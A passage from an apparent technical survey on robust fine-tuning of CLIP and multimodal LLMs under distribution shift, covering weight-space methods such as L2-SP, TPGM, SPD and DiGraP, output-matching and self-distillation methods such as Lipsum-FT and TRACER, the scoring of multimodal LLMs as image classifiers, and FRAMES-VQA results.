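Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay is the same formula with $\theta_0 = 0$. With LoRA, ordinary weight decay pulls the correction towards zero, and therefore the model towards its starting point, so it is roughly the same as L2-SP.

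L2-SP does little to improve CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift. In Nam and colleagues' tests of ViT-B/16, it raised average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 57.1% to 57.3%. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, tested twelve values of $\lambda$ when fine-tuning CLIP on DomainNet's clip art. The strongest penalty kept the model very close to its starting point, but the model scored only 27.3% on clip art and 14.9% on other styles. No value improved accuracy on the other styles by more than 0.4 points. They attribute this to using the same $\lambda$ for every layer, since a penalty strong enough to hold some layers in place also stops others from learning the task.

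Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, gave each layer its own limit. In their method, TPGM, a layer's weights can move freely inside a ball of radius $\gamma$ around their starting values. If they leave the ball, a projection brings them back to its surface:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{\theta - \theta_0}{\max\left(1, \|\theta-\theta_0\|/\gamma\right)}$$

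Suppose a layer has two weights that start at (1, 2), and training moves them to (4, 6). The change is (3, 4), which has length 5. With a radius of 4, the projection multiplies the change by 4/5, giving (2.4, 3.2), so the weights become (3.4, 5.2). With a radius of 5 or more, the projection leaves the weights at (4, 6).

Multiplying the change in the weights by 4/5 is the same as averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights with a mixing coefficient of $\alpha = 0.8$. TPGM is therefore a kind of weight averaging with a separate coefficient for each layer. For some models, a single projection at the end of training is enough.

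The theory behind TPGM uses a linear model with fewer training examples than weights. After projection, its expected error is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon\,\tau + \left(\epsilon + \alpha\|\theta-\theta_0\|\right)\tau_\perp$$

where $\epsilon$ is the distance from the starting weights to the true ones, $\tau$ is the average size of the part of an input that lies in the span of the training data, and $\tau_\perp$ is the average size of the part outside it. Raising $\alpha$ lowers the first term and raises the second, so staying close helps most when the starting model is good and the test data are very different. But the bound is a straight line in $\alpha$ and is always lowest at 0 or 1. It can't explain why intermediate values often work best in practice.

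Choosing the radii by trial and error is impractical, because a ViT-Base model has 154 groups of weights and even two options for each would give more than $10^{45}$ combinations. TPGM learns them instead. After an ordinary training step, it freezes the weights, adjusts the radii to reduce the loss on held-out validation data, and then projects the weights to within those radii. The learned radii were generally smaller for layers near the input. The validation images come from the same source as the training images, so the procedure doesn't directly measure accuracy under shift.

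The extra loop slows training. Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, removed it by reusing the gradient that the next training batch produces anyway. Training with their method, FTP, was 35% faster on average than with earlier projection methods. FTP shrinks a layer's radius when moving further in the current direction would raise the loss on the new batch, and enlarges it otherwise. The learned radii can be so small that the model underfits, so FTP has a setting, $\kappa$, that weakens the shrinking. At $\kappa = 0$ the radii can only grow.

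### Choosing when to intervene

Selective projection decay (SPD), the method that Tian, Huang and Kira proposed, replaces the learned radius with a yes-or-no test. For each layer, it computes

$$c_t = -g_t^\top(\theta_{t-1}-\theta_0)$$

where $g_t$ is the current gradient of the loss. SPD intervenes only if $c_t$ is negative, which means that the layer's movement so far points towards higher loss on the current batch. Momentum could otherwise keep carrying the layer in that direction. The test comes from treating L2-SP's $\lambda$ as something to train, because gradient descent would increase $\lambda$ when this quantity is negative.

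If the test is met, SPD takes the weights $\tilde\theta_t$ that an ordinary step would give and shrinks their change:

$$\theta_t = \tilde\theta_t - \lambda\,\frac{\max(0,\ \gamma_t-\gamma_{t-1})}{\gamma_t}\,(\tilde\theta_t-\theta_0)$$

Here $\gamma_t$ and $\gamma_{t-1}$ are the layer's distances from its starting point after and before the step. At $\lambda = 1$, the layer can change direction but can't move further away. Larger values can pull it closer to the starting point.

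DiGraP uses the same inner product in the opposite case. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, treat fine-tuning as a problem with two goals, a low loss and a short distance from the starting weights. The goals conflict if $g^\top d < 0$, where $d = \theta - \theta_0$, because a step that lowers the loss then moves the layer further away. DiGraP removes some or all of the outward part of the step by replacing the gradient with

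$$g - \omega\,\frac{g^\top d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

The strength $\omega$ starts at 0 and the method adjusts it during training, up to a maximum of 1.

The table compares the two rules on a layer whose weights have changed by (4, 0) so far, with a learning rate of 1 and no momentum. It shows the total change after one more step.

| Gradient | Ordinary step | SPD, λ = 1 | DiGraP, ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
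| (1, −4) | (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | (3, 4) |
| (−1, −4) | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (4, 4) |

With the first gradient, the first weight moves back towards its starting value, but the layer's total distance from its starting point grows from 4 to 5. SPD reduces the distance to 4 using the same projection as in the earlier example, while DiGraP leaves the update unchanged. With the second gradient, moving the layer further from its starting point lowers the loss. SPD allows this, while DiGraP cancels the outward movement and keeps the sideways movement. The pseudocode in the DiGraP paper swaps the two cases, so it is unclear which rule the experiments followed.

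### Results for the weight-based methods

The table shows average accuracy under shift. In the two DomainNet columns, the models learned from photographs and the test images were sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet without labels. In the last column, CLIP learned from ImageNet and the test images came from four shifted versions of ImageNet.

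| Method | ResNet-50, DomainNet | CLIP, DomainNet | CLIP, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.5 | 49.8 | 46.0 |
| L2-SP | 36.2 | 49.9 | 46.1 |
| TPGM | 36.9 | | |
| FTP | 37.6 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| SPD | | | 50.1 |
| DiGraP | 38.0 | 51.3 | |

On CLIP, the gains range from zero to about 4 points. DiGraP's advantage on DomainNet came from sketches and clip art, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on paintings and infographics. All the CLIP scores on DomainNet are below the 58.3% that zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 averaged on the same four styles in Nam and colleagues' tests.

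The ImageNet scores are comparable only with each other, because zero-shot CLIP scored about 20 points lower on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A in this experiment than in other groups' tests, perhaps because the model had to choose among all 1,000 classes instead of the 200 in those sets. Weight averaging scored 55.8%, much higher than any of the methods in the column, but it lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself by 2.7 points. Applying weight averaging to a model fine-tuned with SPD gave 56.5%.

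Tian and colleagues argue that staying closer to the starting weights improves accuracy under shift. Their clip-art experiments suggest that distance is only part of the explanation. One L2-SP model and one SPD model both ended at a distance of 0.34, but the L2-SP model scored 41.1% on other styles and the SPD model scored 45.3%. SPD's advantage must come from which layers moved, or in which directions.

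These methods, except for the projection at the end of training, keep a second copy of the starting weights in memory unless they are combined with LoRA. They have also been tested on models other than CLIP. With LoRA, SPD raised the average score of LLaMA-7B, a text-only language model, from 74.7% to 77.8% on eight commonsense benchmarks, but the fine-tuning data came from the same benchmarks, so this did not test distribution shift. On visual question answering, FTP ranked first on the far OOD sets, while SPD ranked first on in-distribution data and on the near OOD average.

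### Matching the starting model's answers to random text

The size of a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably show how much its outputs will change, so Nam and colleagues looked at what fine-tuning does to CLIP's outputs. They first tested the feature distortion theory, which predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones. But in their CLIP models, the features of DomainNet's sketches, paintings and other shifted images moved further than those of photographs. They suggest that the theory's assumptions of a linear network and a strict separation between familiar and shifted data don't hold for CLIP.

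They then measured how well the image encoder still worked with the text encoder. They generated 10,000 short strings of random tokens, computed CLIP's matching scores between these strings and images before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the squared change. Models whose scores changed less also kept more of their accuracy under shift. This correlation across fine-tuning methods doesn't show that the change in scores causes the drop in accuracy.

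Their method, Lipsum-FT, adds this change to the training loss as a penalty. Each step draws $M$ new random texts with vectors $t_1, \dots, t_M$ and computes

$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(t_m^\top z - t_m^\top z_0\right)^2$$

where $z$ is the image's current feature vector and $z_0$ is the one from the starting model. A change in the features that is orthogonal to all the text vectors costs nothing, because it doesn't affect any of the scores. The random texts have no useful meaning, but together they cover many of the directions in which text can vary.

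On ViT-B/16, Lipsum-FT raised average accuracy on the four shifted ImageNet sets from 57.1% to 62.7%, and accuracy on ImageNet itself from 82.8% to 83.3%. It was still slightly less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Nam and colleagues also changed an earlier method, CAR-FT, into Lipsum-FT one step at a time. CAR-FT used fixed texts about the context of an image, and replacing them with random texts accounted for 2.5 of the 2.7 points gained on DomainNet's infographics.

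Adding weight averaging to Lipsum-FT further improved accuracy under shift. Lipsum-FT must run both the original image encoder and the one being fine-tuned, and it encodes new texts at every step. Nam and colleagues tested it only on three sizes of CLIP.

### Masked images

*Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theory about cause and effect. If every red admiral butterfly in the training photographs sits on a flower, a model can learn to recognise the flower instead of the butterfly. The link between butterfly and flower may not hold in other photographs, and a model pretrained on varied images is less likely to rely on it.

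Their method breaks such links by editing the training images:

1. Use a class activation map, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the predicted label, to find the object.
2. Replace those patches with patches from another image.
3. Penalise any difference between the features that the starting model and the model in training produce for the edited image.

The model also learns to label the original images as usual, but the edited image has no label. If the model being fine-tuned still detects a butterfly because of the flower, its features will differ from the starting model's and the penalty will be large.

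Xiao and colleagues tried several versions on CLIP ViT-B/32, with the results below.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| Matching features on unedited images | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Random patches replaced | 77.6 | 52.7 |
| Background replaced | 77.2 | 52.6 |
| Object replaced | 77.5 | 53.1 |
| Weight averaging, α = 0.5 | 76.6 | 52.4 |

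Matching features without any editing raised accuracy under shift by 7.1 points, and replacing the object added 1.8 more. Replacing random patches instead worked almost as well, so the results only weakly support the causal explanation.

Each training step runs the original image through the model, runs the edited image through both models, and calculates the map. The experiments covered only CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Unlike Lipsum-FT, the method didn't combine well with weight averaging. Mixing in the starting weights could slightly raise accuracy under shift, but only with $\alpha$ close to 1, and it lowered ImageNet accuracy somewhat. Xiao and colleagues suspect that their training moves the weights out of the region where averages of the two models work well.

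### Learning from an averaged teacher

Matching an earlier version of the same model is called self-distillation. The earlier version is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. To find out what different teachers do, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues analysed a simplified CLIP in which each encoder is a single matrix and the text encoder stays frozen. Apart from one quadratic term, the contrastive loss then reduces to a least-squares problem:

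$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\|WX - Y\|^2$$

The columns of $X$ are the $n$ training images. Column $i$ of $Y$ is $n$ times image $i$'s caption vector, minus the sum of all the caption vectors. Fitting $Y$ therefore moves each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions.

Let $W_0$ be the starting weights, $P$ the projection onto the span of the training images and $W^\star$ the smallest matrix that solves the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning ends at

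$$W_0(I-P) + W^\star$$

As in the feature distortion theory, only directions inside the span change. With the starting model as a fixed teacher and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on differences in output, training ends at

$$W_0(I-\alpha P) + \alpha W^\star, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

Weight averaging gives the same result in the simplified model, with the same $\alpha$. A fixed teacher with $\lambda = 1$ is equivalent to averaging the starting and fine-tuned weights equally.

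L2-SP also mixes the old and new weights within the span, but in proportions that vary by direction. In a direction where the training images have a total squared length of $s^2$, the new solution gets a share of $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$. The weights therefore move almost all the way to the new solution in directions that are common in the training data and hardly move in rare ones. According to the formula given by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, L2-SP leaves the weights unchanged in directions outside the span, as the other methods do, although they describe it as blending every direction.

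A fixed teacher has the drawback that the student never fully reaches the new solution. Many methods therefore let the teacher follow the student as an exponential moving average:

$$\text{teacher}_t = m\cdot\text{teacher}_{t-1} + (1-m)\cdot\text{student}_t$$

But once the student stops changing much, each update multiplies the gap between it and the teacher by $m$. With $m = 0.999$, the gap falls below 1% of its initial size after about 4,600 updates, which is less than two passes through ImageNet in batches of 512. The teacher is then nearly identical to the student and no longer restrains it.

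Asadollahzadeh and colleagues propose TRACER, whose teacher is an average of all the student's past weights that favors the beginning and end of training. The student's weights after a fraction $\tau$ of training count in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}$. At the end of training, the first tenth of the run still makes up about 20% of the teacher, whereas an exponential moving average with $m = 0.999$ would retain almost none of it in a ten-epoch run. In their ImageNet experiments, the difference between teacher and student predictions shrank steadily with a moving average but stayed larger and more stable with TRACER.

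They also prove that the student reaches the new solution within the span without the bias that a fixed teacher causes. This result applies to the limit of long training, where the gap also closes, so the pull towards the starting model remains only in runs of limited length.

In a small test, they pretrained a model to recognise handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on digits whose colour usually indicated the digit. Accuracy on the original digits fell by about 38 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 14 with L2-SP, 2 with a fixed teacher and 0.1 with a moving teacher. The next table shows their results for CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and averaged over four shifted sets.

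| Method | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| L2-SP | 82.9 | 57.3 |
| Fixed teacher | 82.1 | 59.6 |
| Finetune like you pretrain | 82.7 | 60.6 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 62.7 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 |

TRACER also uses a contrastive loss and four matching penalties, so its 5.9-point lead over the fixed teacher can't be attributed to the new teacher alone. CaRot is a closer comparison because it combines contrastive training with a moving-average teacher. TRACER leads it by 1.4 points. Several other baselines' scores under distribution shift match those published by Nam and colleagues to within rounding, so the table probably mixes training recipes. Weight averaging scored 64.4% on the same four sets in Xiao and colleagues' comparison.

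TRACER's advantage also depends on the model. On ViT-L/14, TRACER averaged 75.3% on the five shifted sets against 74.1% for CaRot, but on a ResNet-50 version of CLIP the two were equal at 42.7%. An epoch took about 22 minutes with TRACER, 16 with ordinary fine-tuning and 29 with CaRot. TRACER also improved calibration. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues did not test the method on multimodal LLMs.

### Keeping the pretraining objective

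In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2023) keep CLIP's text encoder and contrastive loss during fine-tuning, and turn each label into a caption. They argue against replacing the text encoder with a head and switching to a classification loss.

In Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' tests, this method was 3.5 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning under distribution shift, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The largest gain was on ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.5%. Adding weight averaging improves the results further, and Tian and colleagues note that most of the gain then comes from the averaging.

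Ordinary fine-tuning of a multimodal LLM normally keeps the model's original objective, next-token prediction. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang and colleagues suggest this as one reason why ordinary fine-tuning on visual questions improved accuracy under shift, but they did not test the explanation.

The DiGraP paper provides some indirect evidence. Huang and colleagues turned DomainNet into a question-answering task by asking "What is in the image?" and used a separate model to match each answer to the nearest class name. After fine-tuning on photographs, PaliGemma's average accuracy on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art rose from 41.4% to 69.8%, and LLaVA's rose from 51.5% to 60.4%. In Nam and colleagues' tests, CLIP's average on the same four styles fell from 58.3% to 54.7%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the models' objectives, because the multimodal LLMs, especially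 PaliGemma, started lower and so had less accuracy to lose, and the models differ in many other ways.

The training objective may not be the whole explanation. CLIP fine-tuned with its original loss still scored only 71.3% on ImageNet-R, against 77.7% zero-shot. TRACER's simplified model also uses a contrastive loss, and ordinary fine-tuning still overwrites everything the model knew within the span of the new images. If multimodal LLMs lose less than CLIP, their broader pretraining or their lower starting accuracy on the task may matter as much as the loss function.

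## Why the research concentrated on CLIP-style models

Most of the repair methods described so far were first tested on CLIP or other image classifiers. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li et al., 2025), a survey, comes closest to measuring this imbalance. It calls CLIP's two-encoder design the most researched one and sorts all the methods by whether they change CLIP's text prompts, encoder weights or output features. A separate section on multimodal LLMs mostly covers how developers build them. The survey does not count papers, and no published count seems to exist.

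Other researchers describe the same imbalance in their own areas. Wortsman and colleagues limited their 2021 study to image classification and left object detection and language to future work. In 2025, Huang and colleagues wrote that many researchers had studied robust fine-tuning for images but few had studied it for visual question answering (VQA). They added that earlier robustness work on VQA mostly compared discriminative models or adaptation methods. Those discriminative models are VQA systems, so this remark is not evidence about CLIP. In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the adaptation of multimodal LLMs "comparatively under-explored", but their comparison is with text-only language models. TRACER, a 2026 method whose paper has "multimodal" in its title, was tested only on CLIP.

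These researchers give reasons for their own choices, but none explains why the field as a whole settled on CLIP. Any broader explanation is an inference from dates, scores and costs.

### CLIP's head start

Timing largely explains the focus on CLIP-style models. By 2020, researchers had found no training technique that made image classifiers consistently more robust to natural shifts of ImageNet. According to Wortsman and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was the first model to show consistent gains in robustness. Fine-tuning then removed much of this advantage. The loss was clearly measured, tests for it existed, and anyone could download CLIP's weights, so researchers could study the problem before LLaVA appeared in 2023.

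The ImageNet tests are also convenient. They share ImageNet's labels, so one fine-tuned classifier can take all of them without any change.

Visual question answering also had shifted test sets. VQA-CP dates from 2018, VQA-Rephrasings from 2019, IV-VQA and CV-VQA from 2020, and VQA-CE and AdVQA from 2021. Most of them derive from VQAv2, much as the ImageNet variants derive from ImageNet. They all predate LLaVA, so a shortage of test sets can't be the main reason the research concentrated on CLIP-style models. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang et al., 2025) provided the first standard comparison of robust fine-tuning methods on these sets.

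Another advantage of CLIP is that it can attempt a task before fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues write that averaging a fine-tuned model with its starting model is "only possible" if the starting model can do this. Multimodal LLMs can attempt almost any task, but their answers may come in the wrong form, which probably explains LLaVA's 3.3% on VQAv2. The change in score after fine-tuning then reflects both what the model learned about images and what it learned about the answer format.

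Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided this by turning ImageNet into four-option questions and asking the model for a single-letter answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B then started at 65.5% accuracy, a usable baseline. They chose ImageNet because its photographs are varied and have standard labels, the labels convert easily into multiple-choice questions, and researchers already know the dataset well. Apart from the conversion to multiple choice, these reasons apply equally to CLIP research.

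### Multimodal LLMs as image classifiers

People who wanted an image classifier in 2023 or 2024 had little reason to fine-tune a multimodal LLM. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, tested ten of these models on ImageNet and three smaller datasets of flowers, cars and common objects. They asked each model what was in the picture and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right class name. With the class names listed in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 60.6% on ImageNet, the best of the ten. The CLIP model that LLaVA uses as its vision encoder scored 74.8%, and a larger CLIP model scored 79.2%. On flowers, however, GPT-4 beat LLaVA's encoder, 79.9% to 76.0%.

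Researchers could not test most of the public models on ImageNet in this form because the 1,000 class names did not fit into the models' prompts. Without the class names, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 22.8%, although it has at least 20 times as many weights as its encoder.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause. Rewording the prompt changed ImageNet accuracy by less than three points. Shortening the list of options narrowed the gap between LLaVA and its encoder from 46 points with 100 options to 6 points with two. The table shows what else they tried on ImageNet.

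| Model and method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, free answer | 22.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, most probable class name | 35.3 |
| The same, corrected for how probable each name is without the image | 47.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, linear probe on its last layer | 77.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, projector fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.7 |
| LLaVA's CLIP encoder, zero-shot | 74.8 |
| LLaVA's CLIP encoder, linear classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.2 |

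For the second and third rows, the researchers used the same weights but computed the probability of every class name and took the highest, instead of letting the model write an answer. This is slow because each name has to be scored separately, and LLaVA was still far behind CLIP.

The probe shows that LLaVA's last layer keeps most of the information needed to classify the image, but the model had not been trained enough to turn that information into the right name. LLaVA's training data are public, so Zhang and colleagues could count how often each ImageNet class appeared in them. LLaVA's accuracy was 82.7% on classes with more than 10,000 appearances and 3.0% on classes with fewer than ten. The encoder's accuracy did not rise with these counts, and the pattern disappeared from LLaVA after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

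Captions that mentioned the class also worked as training data. Fine-tuning on them raised accuracy on flowers from 5.9% to 92.0%, compared with 97.6% for fine-tuning on direct classification questions.

After fine-tuning, a multimodal LLM classified about as well as its own encoder, despite being many times larger. This is a practical argument for using CLIP, though no researcher in this group gives it as their reason. Multimodal LLMs also started with low scores and so had less accuracy to lose, which would make the effect that made CLIP interesting harder to find.

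Fine-tuning did, however, make LLaVA worse at answering other questions about ImageNet objects. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to help write 2,000 multiple-choice questions, such as which region the animal in the picture comes from. LLaVA answered about 38% correctly before fine-tuning and 30.6% after fine-tuning on ImageNet alone, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Mixing LLaVA's original instruction data into the fine-tuning raised the score to 49.8%, and the model still scored 84.4% on ImageNet. A CLIP classifier can't fail in this way because it only classifies images.

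### Scoring a written answer

Some of the gap between the two kinds of model came from how researchers scored them. On the cars dataset, an extreme case, all ten multimodal LLMs scored between 0.0% and 0.3% without a list of class names. These scores probably reflect the demand for an exact class name more than an inability to recognize cars, because LLaVA rose from 0.0% to 48.8% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the names instead.

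Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, measured the effect of scoring on newer models. They used 31,250 ImageNet test images from 625 classes and compared three procedures:

- **Free answer:** the model names the object without seeing a list. A text encoder then finds the class name closest in meaning.
- **Exact match:** the model sees all 1,000 names and has to reproduce one of them.
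- **Nearest match:** the model sees the list, and the text encoder maps any answer that is not on it to the closest name.

The table gives accuracy in percent against ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | Free answer | Exact match | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 62.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.2 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 |

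LLaVA-OneVision's score varies by 18.6 points depending on the scoring procedure, enough to change whether it ranks above or below InternVL. Changing the procedure could easily hide a loss like the 4.8-point drop that full fine-tuning caused in CLIP under shift, or show a loss when the model had not changed.

Multiple-choice questions prevent stray answers but make the task easier, and how much easier depends on the wrong options. Accuracy was 10 to 15% lower when the wrong options were ones that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right answer than when they were chosen at random.

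ImageNet's labels were part of the reason GPT-4o scored below CLIP-style models and trained classifiers. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the images and found that 38% contained objects from more than one class. With the new labels, which accept any of the objects present, GPT-4o's best score rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. SigLIP 2, a recent CLIP-style model, rose from 84.1% to 87.1%, and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 90%. The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. A small part of this narrowing may be an artefact, because the new scoring counts any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that show none of the classes, which helps weaker models most.

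Noisy labels affect both kinds of model, but free text adds problems that a CLIP-style classifier doesn't have, especially when no short answer exists. Qiu and colleagues tested CLIP on only one of their five tasks, image-text retrieval, which they scored by how often the right match appeared near the top of a list. They scored LLaVA's captions with four measures of overlap with reference captions. The scores are on such different scales that they do not show which model is more robust. For open questions, Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, used GPT-4 as a judge and reported the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. They point out that this score has no mathematical guarantees because the judge is a black box.

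### Defining OOD when the training data are unknown

Research on classifiers usually distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the images change but the link between image and label stays the same, so $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$ while $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. In a semantic shift, the test set contains classes that the training set lacks. Applying either definition requires knowing the training data, and the second also requires a complete list of classes.

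Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *OODBench* that it is hard to tell which inputs are out-of-distribution for large vision-language models. Many developers release only the weights, or nothing, so researchers can't check the training data. The models also learn from open-ended text, so there is no list of their classes, and even rare objects may have appeared in training. The paper gives this difficulty as a reason why researchers have paid comparatively little attention to these models under shift, and it is one of the few documented explanations.

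In *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models, including CLIP, without fine-tuning. LLaVA scored 98.0% on PACS, a standard test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers suggest that such pictures may have been in the training data. On the Camelyon17 tumour patches, where guessing gives 50%, LLaVA scored 50.8%, Gemini 50.2% and GPT-4V 46.2%. A high score on a distribution-shift test may therefore mean only that similar pictures were in the training data.

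Lin and colleagues propose a definition that does not need the training data. They count an object as OOD if the model probably learned little about it in that kind of picture. The object may be marginal to the scene, like a handbag at the edge of a street photograph, or it may have an unusual form. To find such cases automatically, they use the pointwise mutual information between an image $x$ and a description $c$:

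$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c) = \log\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

The pointwise mutual information between an image and a description is high if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Nobody can compute it directly for web-scale data, but the matching score of an ideally trained contrastive model equals it up to a term that depends only on the image. The researchers therefore had several CLIP-style models score each object in each image and flagged objects with unusually low scores or ranks. Objects that all the models flagged became the hard cases, and objects that only some flagged became the simple ones. After human checks, the benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, and all ten vision-language models they tested did poorly on it.

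This procedure uses CLIP-style models to decide what is unusual for multimodal LLMs, many of which contain a CLIP encoder. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from selecting objects that CLIP encoders match badly, whether or not those objects are rare in training. Lin and colleagues also found negligible overlap in meaning between their data and the training collections of open models, but they can't check this for closed models.

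Undisclosed training data in multimodal LLMs do not fully explain why researchers preferred CLIP, because OpenAI did not release CLIP's 400 million training pairs either. Fine-tuning studies can partly avoid the problem of unknown training data by measuring shift from the fine-tuning data, which the researcher chooses. Studies of multimodal LLMs differ in which data they measure shift from, so "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has several meanings.

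| Study | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | VQAv2, the fine-tuning data | Nine other VQA test sets |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Classification questions about ImageNet-like photographs | Other images, other questions or both |
| Oh, Fang and colleagues | The data from instruction tuning, represented by a similar test set | Other images, translated questions or both |
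| Lin and colleagues | Objects that CLIP-style models match easily with the image | Objects that they match poorly |

The same picture can be classified differently under these distinctions. Li, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of flowers as OOD, and describe OOD data as coming from a distribution that the model did not encounter during training. That is true of their fine-tuning, but a model pretrained on web images has probably seen many flowers. Good accuracy on such a test therefore shows that fine-tuning did not erase an ability, not that the model can handle something new.

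### Cost and access

Experiments on multimodal LLMs take a lot of computing power. Huang and colleagues used eight A40 graphics processors for each experiment, even though they trained only a LoRA correction to the attention layers of PaliGemma-3B, a model they chose partly because it is small. Comparing many methods, each with several settings, multiplies the computation needed. Fine-tuning can also fail. When Zhang, Unell and colleagues added LoRA training of LLaVA's language model on ImageNet, the loss became unstable at every setting they tried, so they reported no result.

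Most repair methods also need the model's weights. Nobody outside the developer can average GPT-4's weights with those of an earlier version or limit how much each layer changes during fine-tuning. In 2024 this excluded the best models. The three proprietary models that Zhang, Unell and colleagues tested did much better on ImageNet than the seven public ones. Even testing a proprietary model depends on its provider. Kisel and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of the newer GPT-5 because problems with OpenAI's interface made reliable evaluation difficult.

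Qiu and colleagues say they selected models with public code and weights, so access is a documented reason for the choice of models in at least one study. Access has become a weaker explanation now that strong open models such as Qwen3-VL exist. Cost may also have steered researchers towards CLIP, but this is an inference.

The continued use of CLIP in 2026 probably has more to do with ease of comparison. Researchers can compare a new method for CLIP directly with a dozen earlier ones tested on the same datasets, often by copying scores from earlier papers, as Asadollahzadeh and colleagues seem to have done. The first researcher to try a method on a multimodal LLM has to rerun every baseline, after choosing a scoring rule and a definition of OOD.

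### Signs of change

In 2022, Qiu and colleagues wrote that researchers had rarely studied how image-text models cope with distribution shift, and in 2024 Zhang, Li and colleagues still found few comprehensive tests of multimodal LLMs. In 2026, ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published TRACER and hosted *Shift Happens*, a session by Ni and Goyal on the robustness and reliability of multimodal foundation models. It covered how models degrade when images or text shift, and whether developers can predict failures before release.

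Most of the new studies test models as their developers released them. Lin, Kisel and their colleagues did no fine-tuning, and *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* measures shift relative to the developers' own instruction tuning. Among the 2025 and 2026 studies of multimodal LLMs discussed here, only those by Huang and colleagues and by Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then tested it across several kinds of shift in both images and questions.

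## Fine-tuning a multimodal LLM to answer questions about images

In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang and colleagues repeated the standard CLIP experiment with a model that generates text answers. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on VQAv2 for ten epochs, with rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers. They then tested it on VQAv2's validation questions and the nine shifted test sets.

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet usually makes it less accurate on most shifted sets, but fine-tuning PaliGemma improved its accuracy on all nine of its shifted sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the type of shift in brackets.

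| Test set | Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT | FTP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (none) | 54.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 86.0 | 81.8 | 87.4 |
| IV-VQA (image) | 64.0 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| CV-VQA (image) | 44.7 | 69.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 67.9 | 68.9 |
| VQA-Rephrasings (question) | 50.1 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| VQA-CP (answer) | 54.3 | 86.2 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
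| VQA-CE (combined) | 30.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 72.7 | 64.1 | 73.5 |
| AdVQA (adversarial) | 30.5 | 49.8 | 42.9 | 45.7 | 51.0 | 50.9 |
| **Near OOD average** | **45.7** | **75.1** | **67.4** | **73.4** | **72.3** | **75.9** |
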